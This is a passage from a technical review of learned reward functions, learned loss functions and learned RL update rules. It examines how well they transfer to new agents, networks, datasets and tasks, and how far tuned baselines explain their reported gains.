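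McKinney and colleagues looked for an explanation in the clips used to train the rewards. With 8 million steps, the sampler soon ran well, so most comparisons were between two clips of good running. With 1 million steps, the clips covered the whole range from poor to good. They hypothesize that the large-budget reward fits good running closely but has too little data on the behaviour an agent goes through as it improves from poor to good.

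For example, suppose nearly all the comparisons are between running at speed 8 and running at speed 10. The network learns that 10 is better than 8, but almost nothing in the data determines the reward it assigns to standing still or to speed 2. If it assigns more to standing still than to speed 2, a new agent has no reason to start moving. The error doesn't affect the sampler, which already runs much faster. The clips are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. A direct test would add comparisons of poor behaviour to a large-budget dataset and check whether new agents recover.

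The budget effect did not appear clearly when McKinney and colleagues used a simpler setting, a ten-by-ten grid with a reward of 10 in one corner. Samplers and new agents both improved with a larger budget and then levelled off, and the new agents did slightly better. After 400,000 steps, the learned rewards moved away from the true one by a standard measure of distance between reward functions, but this did no visible harm. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a sampler on so small a grid either finds the best policy or fails completely, rather than declining gradually.

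### Averaging five reward models

McKinney and colleagues tested an ensemble as a remedy. They trained five reward networks, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, put their outputs on a common scale and used the average as the reward. The test environment was a 20-by-20 grid divided by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earns reward for staying in the inside half, so the sampler spends most of its time there and the comparisons contain little about the outside.

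With a single network, retraining produced some new agents that did much better than their samplers and almost as many that did much worse, earning close to nothing. With five networks, every new agent did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with one network or five, so the benefit of using five appeared only after retraining.

It worked because networks trained without data for some squares give those squares arbitrary values, a few of them very high. Suppose the inside is worth 10, and one network's values for 200 unfamiliar outside squares scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 4. The highest of 200 independent normal draws is, on average, about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-valued outside square will therefore typically get about 11, and an agent that finds the best policy for this reward will go there. If five networks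 make independent errors, their average has a standard deviation of 4/√5, or about 1.8, and its highest outside value is about 5, so the agent stays inside.

Averaging the five networks doesn't remove errors they all share, and networks trained on nearly the same data may well share some. The ensemble makes extreme values less likely in the outside half of the grid but adds no information about it. McKinney and colleagues demonstrated the remedy in this small environment and caution that what helps at this scale may not help in larger problems.

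### Repaired rewards in longer training

More recent work applied the retraining test to rewards that are only partly learned. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a hand-written proxy reward that leads agents astray and learn a correction g from preferences:

r(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′).

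In one of their tasks, an agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The proxy reward puts the cost of treatment first, while the true reward measures the risk to the patient's health. In each round, the method trains an agent on the current reward and compares its behaviour with a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few expert demonstrations. A program makes the choices using the true reward, as in McKinney and colleagues' experiments.

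The fitting procedure discourages corrections where the proxy already ranks behaviour correctly. Where the proxy is wrong, the procedure favours lowering the reward for the worse behaviour over raising it for the better one. Replacing the reference policy with a random one made little difference, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the range of situations that the comparisons cover. This is consistent with the idea that the HalfCheetah rewards were fragile more because of missing data than because of too few comparisons.

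Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then froze the repaired rewards and trained new policies with three new seeds on glucose monitoring, traffic control and pandemic lockdown rules. In all three tasks, the new policies came close to the best achievable performance. This may have been an easier test than HalfCheetah. During repair, policies in these tasks started with the reference policy's weights. If the new policies did too, the comparisons covered their initial behaviour well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used PPO throughout, so they did not test the change of learning algorithm that Booth and colleagues studied.

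Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also let training run well past the number of steps used during repair. Performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks. In glucose monitoring it eventually deteriorated, even though the same reward had produced good policies from new seeds. Extra training can lead a policy to behaviour that no comparison covered, but the experiment does not establish that this caused the decline. They advise retraining for the same number of steps as during repair, so training length is one of the conditions under which the reward is known to work.

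## Loss functions learned for supervised tasks

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples paired with correct answers, such as labelled photographs. Unlike the rewards in the food and maze tasks, a learned loss can't help or hurt by changing exploration, because the model's behaviour doesn't affect which examples it sees. But the loss still affects the model through a particular learner, often gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, and the search for a loss can exploit that learner's properties.

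The usual losses are squared error for predicting numbers and cross-entropy for choosing among classes. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class.

### Differentiating through a training step

Bechtle, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Learning via Learned Loss*, replaced the loss with a small neural network. It takes the correct answer y and the model's prediction f_θ(x) and outputs a number M_φ(y, f_θ(x)). A training step changes the model's parameters θ to

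θ′ = θ − α ∇M_φ(y, f_θ(x)),

where α is the learning rate and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The outer loop then measures an ordinary loss L at θ′. Because θ′ depends on φ, the chain rule shows how φ affects the result:

dL/dφ = (dL/dθ′)(dθ′/dφ).

The outer loop moves φ in the direction that lowers L, and repeats. Bechtle and colleagues call the method ML³.

In the simplest case, the model is a single number θ, the ordinary loss is L = θ²/2, and the learned loss is φθ²/2, so the search can learn only the multiplier φ. One step gives θ′ = (1 − αφ)θ, and the derivative of the ordinary loss after that step is dL/dφ = −α(1 − αφ)θ². With θ = 1, α = 0.1 and φ = 1, this is −0.09, so raising φ lowers the loss. The search will keep raising φ until it reaches 10, where one step takes θ to zero.

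### When a better loss is only a bigger step

The search in this example has found a learning rate. Under gradient descent,

θ − α∇(cL) = θ − (cα)∇L,

so multiplying the loss by c does the same as multiplying the learning rate by c. This is also true of gradient descent with momentum. The table shows the ordinary loss on two tasks after five steps from θ = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Task | At the start | Trained on the plain loss | Trained on ten times the loss |
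|---|---|---|---|
| Search task, θ²/2 | 0.5 | 0.174 | 0 |
| New task, 3θ²/2 | 1.5 | 0.042 | 1,536 |

On the search task, each step on the plain loss multiplies θ by 0.9, while the scaled loss takes θ to zero in one step. The new task's loss has three times the curvature. Each step on the plain loss then multiplies θ by 0.7, but each step on the scaled loss multiplies it by 1 − 3 = −2, which moves θ past the minimum to twice its previous distance.

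One can check for this by retuning the ordinary loss's learning rate before crediting the learned loss. The ordinary loss also reaches zero in one step with a rate of 1 on the search task and 1/3 on the new task. The scaled loss needs rates of 0.1 and 1/30, respectively. When each loss uses its best rate, the two perform equally well on both tasks.

A fair comparison should choose the learning rates on validation data, from a range wide enough that the best rate isn't at either end. It should also retune any weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, because multiplying the loss by ten without changing the decay makes the decay ten times weaker relative to the loss.

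Adam, a widely used alternative to plain gradient descent, largely removes the effect of a constant scale. It keeps a running average m of the gradients and another, v, of their squares, and moves each parameter by −α m/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant. Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies both m and √v by ten, so their ratio stays the same. All four runs in the table would follow the same path under Adam, apart from the effect of ε. Adam does not cancel a scale that changes during training, because m and v average over different numbers of past steps. It also does not cancel a change in how much the loss weighs some examples against others.

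### Transfer tests of ML³

Bechtle and colleagues learned a loss on one sine curve and tested it on ten others with different heights and shifts. They learned another on one task of distinguishing two kinds of digit and tested it on four more. On average over five seeds, models trained with the learned losses did better on the new tasks than models trained with the ordinary ones. But every run used a learning rate of 0.001, so the improvement could have come from a better-shaped loss or from larger steps. In an earlier version, *Meta-Learning via Learned Loss* (2019), Chebotar, Molchanov and colleagues learned the inner learning rate together with the loss, which also mixes the two effects.

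Results were more mixed on inverse dynamics, the task of predicting the forces a robot arm needs for a given movement. On a simulated two-joint arm, the learned loss did worse than squared error. On a seven-joint arm, the model trained faster with the learned loss but reached the same final accuracy, which one might also expect from a higher learning rate.

Bechtle and colleagues found clearer evidence of a useful shape when they gave the outer loop extra information. One task was to recover the frequency ω of a wave sin(ωx) from samples. As a function of ω, the squared error has many local minima where gradient descent can get stuck. They gave the outer loop the true frequency and scored each trained model by how far its ω was from it. The resulting loss had a single minimum and worked better than squared error. A constant multiplier could not have done this, since scaling a function does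 not move its minima. Similarly, giving the outer loop the arms' true inertia produced the best loss for both arms.

The method also works for agents. On two simulated control tasks, learned losses reached 80% of task performance with, on average, a fifth of the samples that PPO needed. A loss learned with a two-layer policy network also trained networks with other numbers of layers, with only mild variation. A loss learned on goals to one side of the starting point worked for goals on the other side, but in that test the loss network also set the learning rate.

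### Baikal, an evolved formula

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen (2019), in *Improved Training Speed, Accuracy, and Data Utilization Through Loss Function Optimization*, searched over written formulas instead. Their program builds each formula as a tree of operations such as addition, division and logarithm, trains an image classifier with it for 2,000 steps, and recombines and mutates the formulas that do well. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one run found a loss they named Baikal:

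L = −(1/n) Σ (log yᵢ − xᵢ/yᵢ).

Here n is the number of classes, yᵢ is the predicted probability of class i, and xᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. A further search over the coefficients gave a version called BaikalCMA.

| Loss | Validation accuracy after 2,000 steps | Test accuracy after 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 97.00% | 98.99% |
| Baikal | 98.38% | 99.33% |
| BaikalCMA | 99.02% | 99.47% |

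Baikal also worked with a different network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It beat cross-entropy at every training length Gonzalez and Miikkulainen tried, and by more in the shorter runs.

The formula suggests that part of the gain comes from taking larger steps. At the start of training, a network gives each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1. The logarithms in Baikal then cancel out in the gradient, and the remaining term has a gradient 1/0.1 = 10 times as large as that of cross-entropy. Training with Baikal at the MNIST learning rate of 0.01 therefore begins like training with cross-entropy at 0.1. With BaikalCMA's coefficients, the factor is about 50. CIFAR-10 also has ten classes, so Baikal's factor of 10 applies there too.

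Later in training, Baikal pushes the model's confidence back down if the probability of the correct class rises above 1/√n, where n is the number of classes, because the loss is lowest at that value. Changing the learning rate cannot produce this effect. With two classes the minimum is at 0.71, the value Gonzalez and Miikkulainen read from their plot, and with ten it is at 0.32. They believe the effect reduces overfitting, and in support they found that Baikal's advantage grew as they shrank the training set.

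Both the starting factor and the minimum depend on the number of classes. With 100 classes, the factor would be 100 and the minimum would be at 0.1. Moving from ten classes to 100 would therefore test the formula more severely than moving from digits to photographs did.

### Better-tuned baselines

In *Optimizing Loss Functions Through Multivariate Taylor Polynomial Parameterization*, Gonzalez and Miikkulainen (2020) replaced the trees with a cubic polynomial that has eight adjustable numbers. On MNIST, this method, TaylorGLO, needed 448 short training runs instead of 11,120. On CIFAR-10, it raised the accuracy of AllCNN-C by 3.1 percentage points but made no detectable difference to Wide ResNet 28-5, which scored 95.48% with the learned loss and 95.56% with cross-entropy. They took the training settings for CIFAR-10 from earlier papers.

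In *Learning Symbolic Model-Agnostic Loss Functions via Meta-Learning*, Raymond, Chen and colleagues (2022) reran TaylorGLO and compared it with cross-entropy baselines whose learning rate and number of steps they had tuned. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Experimenters | Cross-entropy | TaylorGLO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Gonzalez and Miikkulainen | 76.38% | 79.01% | 2.63 |
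| AlexNet | Raymond and colleagues | 84.56% | 85.01% | 0.45 |
| AllCNN-C | Gonzalez and Miikkulainen | 89.65% | 92.71% | 3.06 |
| AllCNN-C | Raymond and colleagues | 92.39% | 92.65% | 0.26 |

Most of the learned loss's advantage is gone, and cross-entropy on the better-tuned AllCNN-C comes close to what the learned loss first achieved. The two teams' implementations may differ in other ways, so tuning may not explain the whole change. Raymond and colleagues conclude that some of the gains in earlier work probably came from implicit tuning.

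They tested this directly with their method, EvoMAL, which evolves formulas and then adjusts the coefficients by differentiating through a training step, as ML³ does. They trained AllCNN-C with EvoMAL and with cross-entropy at a range of learning rates, with five runs at each rate. At low rates, EvoMAL's lead was artificially large because the learned loss compensated for the small steps. At high rates it compensated for the large steps, but some runs failed to converge. Near the best rate, EvoMAL still did consistently better, so in this case the learned loss did more than change the effective learning rate. The test covers only one network and one dataset. All their models used gradient descent with momentum, so it also doesn't show how much of the lead would remain under Adam.

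### A familiar trick in a new formula

Tuning the learning rate may still leave the baseline too weak. Two of the formulas that EvoMAL found have, apart from a tiny constant, the form

φ₀ |log(φ₁p)|,

where p is again the probability of the correct class. With φ₀ = φ₁ = 1 this is cross-entropy. Changing φ₀ only rescales the loss, which amounts to changing the learning rate. If φ₁ is 1.1, the loss reaches zero at p = 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and rises again beyond it, so training discourages higher confidence.

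Label smoothing, a standard technique, has a similar effect. It lowers the target for the correct class from 1 to 1 − ψ + ψ/C and gives each other class a target of ψ/C, where C is the number of classes and ψ is a small number. With ten classes and ψ = 0.1, the target for the correct class is also 0.91. Raymond and colleagues plotted the internal representations of networks trained with each method and found similar, tighter clusters of images from the same class. The methods differ in that label smoothing also pulls the wrong classes towards equal probabilities, while the learned formula puts a loss only on the correct class.

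The accuracy tables for EvoMAL compare it with ordinary cross-entropy. Showing that a formula of this kind offers something new would require a baseline with a tuned ψ as well as a tuned learning rate. A later thesis, *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), attributes the gains from learned losses to implicit tuning of the learning rate, label smoothing, and better-calibrated penalties for outliers.

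### From ten classes to a hundred

Raymond and colleagues also applied losses learned on CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, using the same network each time. The table shows error rates on CIFAR-100.

| Network | Cross-entropy | ML³ | TaylorGLO | EvoMAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 52.6% | 77.4% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| VGG-16 | 30.3% | 31.7% | 31.6% | 31.2% |
| AllCNN-C | 28.3% | 28.2% | 41.9% | 28.1% |
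| ResNet-18 | 24.7% | 60.0% | 24.4% | 23.3% |
| PreResNet | 29.1% | 28.4% | 29.9% | 29.0% |
| Wide ResNet | 22.9% | 24.5% | 22.9% | 22.4% |
| SqueezeNet | 31.8% | 34.0% | 31.8% | 31.7% |

EvoMAL's losses transferred best. They beat cross-entropy on five of the seven networks, though only the gains on ResNet-18 and Wide ResNet were clearly larger than the variation between runs. On AlexNet and VGG-16, every method beat cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 but lost to it on CIFAR-100. Raymond and colleagues take this as a sign of meta-overfitting.

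The worst failure was ML³ on ResNet-18, where the learned loss cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 6.6% to 5.8% but more than doubled the error on CIFAR-100. Raymond and colleagues suggest that losses written as formulas generalise better than neural-network losses. However, a simple formula does not guarantee good generalisation, since TaylorGLO's polynomial did badly on AllCNN-C.

Some of these failures may be due to scale. An untrained network gives each class a probability of about 0.1 on CIFAR-10 but 0.01 on CIFAR-100, so a learned loss starts in a different range and its gradients may be far too large or too small. Raymond and colleagues transferred the losses without further tuning, so their results don't show whether a new learning rate would have fixed them. Retuning both losses on CIFAR-100 would show whether each formula has the wrong shape or only needs a different step size. The untuned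 comparison is still useful to anyone who wants a loss that works without adjustment.

On Wide ResNet, the loss that EvoMAL learned on CIFAR-10 had an error of 22.4% on CIFAR-100, slightly lower than the 22.8% for losses it learned on CIFAR-100 itself. The comparison favors the transferred loss, which was the best of five searches, while the 22.8% is an average over all five. The result is therefore weak evidence that CIFAR-10 is the better dataset to search on.

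*Learnable Loss Geometries with Mirror Descent for Scalable and Convergent Meta-Learning* (2025) tests a related kind of learned objective across datasets. Its method keeps the ordinary loss and learns how to turn the gradient into a parameter update. After meta-training on miniImageNet, a set of everyday photographs, the method classified images from three other collections, including ones of birds and cars, more accurately than other methods based on gradient descent. The paper suggests that the learned geometry reflects the network as well as the data, and the network did not change between datasets. In general, a learned geometry can absorb a learning rate just as a learned loss can, because doubling every update is the same as doubling α.

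## Learned policy losses tested on new tasks, networks and robots

Unlike a classifier, an agent gathers its own training data. A learned policy loss can therefore help by making the agent explore, but its success may depend on more conditions than that of a learned loss for a classifier.

The simplest hand-written policy loss adds up −R log π(a|s) over the agent's actions, where π(a|s) is the probability the policy gave action a in situation s, and R is the return that followed. Lowering this loss makes actions with high returns more likely. In 2018 and 2019, two research teams replaced such formulas with neural networks, then froze the networks and used them to train new agents in conditions not used in the search for the loss.

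### Evolving a loss

In *Evolved Policy Gradients*, Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2018) searched for losses that train simulated robots. Their loss network receives the agent's last 512 or 1,024 steps, including observations, actions, the ends of episodes and the probabilities that the agent's policy gives to possible actions. The network also receives a small memory, a set of weights that the loss's own gradients update during training. In four of the seven tasks, the network received no reward because the observations were enough to identify the task.

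The outer loop uses evolution strategies, a method that needs no gradient through the agent's training. It makes 64 copies of the loss parameters φ and adds different random noise, σε_v, to each copy v. Each copy then trains four new agents, which start with random policies and face randomly drawn versions of the task. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the versions differ in gravity, friction, body mass and limb thickness. The copy's score F_v is the average return of its four agents once training is over, and the update is

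φ ← φ + (δ/64σ) Σ F_v ε_v,

where δ is the step size. Noise that came with a high score thus pulls φ in its own direction. Averaging over four agents makes it harder for a loss to score well by drawing easy versions of the task. In practice, Houthooft and colleagues used each copy's rank instead of its raw score. They also mixed in the loss from PPO at the start and phased it out over the first 500 of 5,000 rounds.

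A learned loss is judged only by how well the agent performs after training, so it can make the agent spend time early in training on behaviour that earns little reward. In one task, Hopper had to find out from its reward whether to hop forwards or backwards. Agents trained with the learned loss tried both directions and settled on the right one, while most PPO agents stopped improving.

In *Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018), agents trained with the learned losses improved faster and reached higher returns than agents trained with PPO on new versions of the training tasks. One of the paper's NIPS reviewers pointed out that this comparison leaves out the resources used to find the loss. For Reacher, a simulated arm, the search took about 196 million steps for each of 256 parallel agents, or about 50 billion in total. The PPO agents in that comparison trained for 65,536 steps each. The tests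 also used small batches of experience, which PPO has trouble learning from.

Because the agents used Adam, a learned loss could not have performed better here just by being larger. But the learned losses often produced gradients that started small and grew as the agent gathered more information about its task. Adam does not cancel this growth, which may suit one network or training length better than another.

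### A new direction, new networks and longer training

Houthooft and colleagues tested transfer to new tasks on the ant, a four-legged robot that has to walk to a target. During the search, every target was on the right. They compared the learned loss with RL², in which a trained recurrent network learns by updating its internal state, and MAML, which learns starting weights that a few gradient steps can adapt to a new task.

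With targets on the right, all three methods reached about the same performance. RL² did so almost immediately. MAML needed one gradient step, based on 8,192 steps of experience, and a new agent trained from scratch on the learned loss needed as much experience.

When the targets were on the left, the RL² agent still walked right, though more slowly. The MAML agent also walked right after one gradient step. After ten, each using another 8,192 steps of experience, it did better than the RL² agent but still learned far more slowly than agents trained on the evolved loss, which soon reached the targets. Houthooft and colleagues conclude that RL² and MAML had overfitted to the trained direction. They attribute the evolved loss's success to the loss being separate from the policy. A policy's weights can encode a tendency to walk right, but every agent trained on the loss starts with new weights.

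The test was easier than the change of direction suggests. One of the loss's inputs was the reward for approaching the target, which indicated when the ant was going the wrong way. The ant also began with a random rotation. If that covered a full circle, the search had already included walking in every direction relative to the ant's body. Still, RL², trained on the same task, failed the test. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, says evolved losses generalise better than MAML on several simulated-robot tasks, but the comparison outside the trained range used only the ant. Another NIPS reviewer asked how large a change the loss could handle before it failed.

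The remaining tests went less well. Houthooft and colleagues took a loss learned on Walker, a two-legged robot, with policy networks of two layers and 64 tanh units per layer. They then used it to train three other kinds of network:

- two layers of 256 tanh units
- two layers of 64 ReLU units
- four layers of 64 tanh units

All three learned to walk to some extent, but Houthooft and colleagues say the results were worse than with the original network. They show learning curves but don't quantify the loss in performance. One possible cause is that the same gradient at a network's output changes its behaviour by different amounts depending on the network's width, depth and type of unit. Training the same networks with PPO would show whether they are simply harder to train.

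The test of longer training used a Hopper loss from a search in which each agent received 128 policy updates. New agents were trained with this loss for 1,536 updates, twelve times as many. Their performance declined once training passed 128 updates and eventually collapsed.

Houthooft and colleagues fixed this by starting the inner loop with policies that earlier inner loops had trained, instead of always starting with a random policy. The inner loops did not get longer, but the loss now had to work for trained agents as well as untrained ones. Agents trained with the new loss kept improving well beyond 128 updates. McKinney and colleagues suspected the reverse problem in HalfCheetah, that the learned rewards had too little data on poor behaviour to guide an untrained agent.

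In the conference version of their paper, Houthooft and colleagues keep only the ant test in the main text. They also say that a loss evolved for the ant would be unlikely to work at all on a very different task, such as the video game Space Invaders, whereas the same hand-written loss can train agents on both.

### One loss shared by twenty agents

In *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Objectives* (2019), Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber tried to learn a loss that would work on very different robots. For each step of the agent's experience, their loss network receives the reward, the action taken, the action the current policy would take, the time, and value estimates for the current and next situations. It reads the steps in reverse order so its assessment of an action can depend on later rewards.

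The network does not receive the agent's observations, and it averages over the components of each action, so the same loss can train robots with different sensors and different numbers of joints. It has about 15,000 parameters, compared with 384,000 for an agent.

MetaGenRL normally trains 20 agents at once, divided equally among the environments in the search. Each agent has its own policy, stored experience and critic, a network that estimates the return Q(s, a) from taking action a in situation s. The critics learn in the usual hand-designed way, whereas some later update rules also learn what to predict. All 20 policies learn from the same loss L_φ. One update changes a policy's parameters from θ to θ′, and the critic then estimates the return from the action that the updated policy would take. As in ML³, the outer loop differentiates through the update, here to find dQ/dφ, the effect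 of φ on the critic's estimate. This is a second-order gradient because θ′ already contains a gradient. MetaGenRL sums these derivatives over all the agents and moves φ in the direction that raises the critics' estimates.

For example, suppose a policy has a single parameter θ, which is also its action, and every critic gives the action a value of −(θ − 2)², so the best action is 2. If the loss is −φθ and the learning rate is 0.1, an update gives θ′ = θ + 0.1φ. With φ = 1, an agent at θ = 0 moves to 0.1, and dQ/dφ is 0.38, which favours a larger φ. An agent at θ = 3 moves to 3.1, further from the best action, and its derivative is −0.22. The sum is 0.16, so φ still rises, but the agent at 3 keeps getting worse. A loss that always pushes actions upwards can't improve both agents, so the loss has to use its other inputs, such as the rewards, to determine which way each agent should move.

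MetaGenRL improves the loss while the agents are still learning, so it needs much less experience than evolution. A search with 20 agents took 12 million steps. Each update to the loss considers the effect of only one policy update, which can cause short-horizon bias. Kirsch and colleagues tried looking three and five updates ahead, but three made the results slightly more variable and five made them worse, possibly because the gradients became less reliable.

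### Results on familiar and new environments

Kirsch and colleagues froze each loss and used it to train new agents for 1 million steps in HalfCheetah, Hopper and a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls. They also ran RL² and Evolved Policy Gradients in the same environments. The table shows average returns, with "new" marking an environment that was not part of the search.

| Method | Environments in the search | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Lunar Lander |
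|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGenRL | HalfCheetah, Hopper | 2,185 | 2,439 | 18 (new) |
| Evolved Policy Gradients | HalfCheetah, Hopper | −571 | 20 | −540 (new) |
| RL² | HalfCheetah, Hopper | 5,180 | 289 | −479 (new) |
| MetaGenRL | HalfCheetah, Lunar Lander | 2,552 | 2,363 (new) | 258 |
| Evolved Policy Gradients | HalfCheetah, Lunar Lander | −701 | 8 (new) | −707 |
| RL² | HalfCheetah, Lunar Lander | 2,218 | 5 (new) | 283 |

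RL² sometimes did best on environments it had trained on, but it failed on both new ones, as it had with the ant. MetaGenRL did almost as well on Hopper when it had not trained on that environment as when it had.

The scores for Evolved Policy Gradients are weak evidence about transfer, because its losses also failed on familiar environments. They may have failed partly because they were tested over much longer training runs than the search had used. Kirsch and colleagues used inner loops of about 8,200 steps in the search, then tested the losses for 1 million steps, about 122 times as long. Houthooft and colleagues had already seen a loss break down within twelve times its original training length. Consistent with this, agents trained on Hopper with a loss evolved on HalfCheetah and Hopper improved at first and then got worse. The search may also have been too short, since it stopped at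 1 billion steps, while 5,000 rounds with 256 agents and inner loops of this length would take about 10 billion.

MetaGenRL's other results give a better idea of how general its losses were. PPO and DDPG are hand-designed algorithms, and this version of DDPG includes later refinements known as TD3.

| Learned loss or algorithm | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGenRL, from Hopper and Lunar Lander | 4,160 (new) | 2,966 | 146 |
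| MetaGenRL, from Hopper | 3,646 (new) | 2,937 | −62 (new) |
| MetaGenRL, from Lunar Lander | 4,366 (new) | 2,717 (new) | 244 |
| PPO | 1,455 | 1,894 | 187 |
| DDPG | 8,315 | 2,718 | 288 |

On HalfCheetah, losses trained without that environment outperformed the two losses in the earlier table that were trained on it, which is the opposite of what meta-overfitting would produce. But on Lunar Lander, the losses trained without that environment scored 18 and −62, well below PPO. REINFORCE, the most basic hand-written algorithm in the comparison, scored at least 120.

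Adding environments to the search did not solve this. A loss learned with 40 agents on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant averaged −148 on Lunar Lander. Kirsch and colleagues also found no significant benefit on Hopper from a more varied search. They suggest that the loss cannot distinguish environments well without observations, or that the method's settings needed retuning for the larger searches. If the first explanation is right, leaving out observations lets the loss run on any robot but limits how much it can learn from training on several.

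### How far the claim of generality goes

HalfCheetah and Hopper are both legged robots in the same simulator, rewarded for moving forwards, so they differ less than Kirsch and colleagues suggest when they call the test environments entirely different from those in the search. Lunar Lander is a vehicle with engines and a different goal, so the best evidence for generality is the loss learned on Lunar Lander alone, which beat PPO on both legged robots. Transfer in the other direction failed. The new agents also had the same network sizes, kind of critic and learning rates as those in the search, so the results don't show whether the loss would work with a different learner.

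Each MetaGenRL average in the two tables comes from six searches, with two new agents trained on each resulting loss. The 12 runs are not fully independent, because two agents trained on the same loss share its faults. The Evolved Policy Gradients averages come from only three searches and six agents. MetaGenRL's results on Lunar Lander varied widely because some agents got stuck early in training. Leaving out the four worst of the 12 runs made the results look much better, but someone using the loss on a new task would still risk such runs.

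MetaGenRL's learned losses transferred better than earlier ones and often beat PPO, but DDPG, the hand-designed algorithm that MetaGenRL extends, scored almost twice as high as the best of them on HalfCheetah and slightly higher on Lunar Lander. On Hopper, the loss learned on Lunar Lander matched DDPG, and two losses that had trained on Hopper beat it. DDPG improves a policy by following the critic's gradient directly. Kirsch and colleagues prevented the learned loss from doing this, so it could not simply reproduce DDPG.

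### Longer searches helped on Hopper and hurt on Lunar Lander

Kirsch and colleagues also tested losses from five stages of a single search on HalfCheetah and Lunar Lander, using each frozen loss to train three new agents on Hopper. The loss frozen after 28,000 steps per agent barely helped. The one frozen after 86,000 steps produced consistent progress, and later versions trained agents faster and more reliably. Further selection on the search environments therefore improved performance on a new one, which is the opposite of a meta-level Goodhart effect.

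The result was different when Kirsch and colleagues both searched and tested on Lunar Lander. Early in the search, the agents learned to land, and from then on MetaGenRL was adjusting the loss for agents that were already good. Later versions of the loss appeared to be worse at training untrained agents, even though the agents in the search were still doing well. This looks like a meta-level Goodhart effect, although they examined only one search in this way.

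They suspect that the loss no longer contained information it had once encoded about the early stages of learning, which would also explain why some new agents got stuck. They propose keeping older policies among the agents in the search, or stopping the search earlier. The first proposal resembles the change that made the Hopper loss work for longer training, except that Houthooft and colleagues had to add experienced agents to a search full of beginners.

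## Update rules learned in grid worlds and Atari games

In MetaGenRL, the critics still learned by a hand-designed rule. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) extends the search to that rule as well. Its update rule, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), determines both what an agent predicts about its situation and how the predictions affect its policy.

### A prediction with no fixed meaning

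An agent trained with LPG outputs a policy, π(a|s), and a vector, y(s), of 30 positive numbers that add up to 1 and have no meaning at first. A hand-designed method such as A2C would replace y(s) with the value of the state, which is the return the agent can expect from there.

LPG is a recurrent network, so it processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information along. Like MetaGenRL's loss network, it reads the agent's experience from last to first, in segments of 20 steps. At each step it receives the reward, whether the episode ended, the discount factor, the probability the policy gave to the chosen action, and the predictions for the current and next situations. It receives neither the observation nor the action itself, so it works in any game with a list of possible actions. A later, time-aware version also receives the agent's progress through its training.

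For each step the network produces a number π̂ and a target list ŷ. The agent's parameters θ then move in the direction

Δθ ∝ E[π̂ ∇log π(a|s) − α_y ∇KL(y(s) ‖ ŷ)].

The first term makes the chosen action more likely if π̂ is positive and less likely if it is negative, so π̂ has the same role as the return R in the simplest hand-written policy loss. The second term moves the prediction y(s) towards ŷ, and α_y sets how strongly. KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

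At the start of the search, y has no effect on behaviour. The outer loop can improve learning by giving it a use, because the network receives only 20 steps at a time and some training episodes last 2,000. If a reward arrives 200 steps after the action that earned it, the network never receives the two together. Predictions can connect them through bootstrapping, which means learning one prediction from a later one. Situations shortly before the reward get a distinctive y, then situations 20 steps earlier get one because they lead there, and after about ten such stages the distinctive predictions extend back to the action.

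Oh and colleagues found that LPG had learned something close to a value function. They trained a small network to recover the true values of states from y in unfamiliar grid worlds. For the discount factor in use, this network was almost as accurate as one trained on conventional value estimates, and for lower discount factors it was more accurate. When they gave the rule a ready-made value function and let it learn only π̂, it did much worse than LPG and was not clearly better than A2C.

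### From fifteen toy tasks to Atari

The search used 15 small tasks: five grid worlds with objects in fixed places, five grid worlds where the objects moved between episodes, and five chains in which the agent's first action determined a reward at the end. The outer loop trained 960 agents in parallel for about 10 billion steps in total and differentiated through five policy updates at a time.

During the search, an automatic tuner chose each task's learning rate. Without it, a task with too high a rate would favour a small π̂ while another task favoured a large one. The same interaction between scale and learning rate affects learned losses for classifiers. The search tended to be very unstable when Oh and colleagues fixed the rates instead.

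They then used the finished rule, LPG, to train new agents on 57 Atari games. The agents outperformed humans on 14 of them, although nothing in the search had resembled an Atari screen. A2C was better overall on Atari, but LPG beat it on most of the toy tasks. LPG's advantage over a hand-designed method was therefore limited to the tasks used in the search, which is meta-overfitting in the broad sense, even though much of what it had learned carried over to Atari.

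The Atari games were also not entirely held out, because Oh and colleagues picked the best rule and its settings by their scores on Breakout and Boxing, then included both games in the 57 they reported. This probably made little difference to the total, and LPG learned slowly on Breakout anyway. For the Atari runs, they also subtracted a learned baseline from π̂, a hand-designed addition that helped slightly.

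LPG beat humans on more games as Oh and colleagues added toy tasks to the search, and the chain tasks helped most. But they compared only three sets, which differed in both the number and the kind of tasks. Jackson and colleagues pointed out that this makes it impossible to tell which mattered, and designed their own experiments to separate the two.

### Five good levels against sixty-four random ones

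Jackson and colleagues kept LPG's network and drew random sets of up to 1,024 levels from the same distribution of varied grid worlds, so the sets differed systematically only in size. They ran a separate search on each set and tested the resulting rules on four games from MinAtar, a collection of simplified Atari games. Scores rose with the number of levels, significantly on three games and weakly on the fourth.

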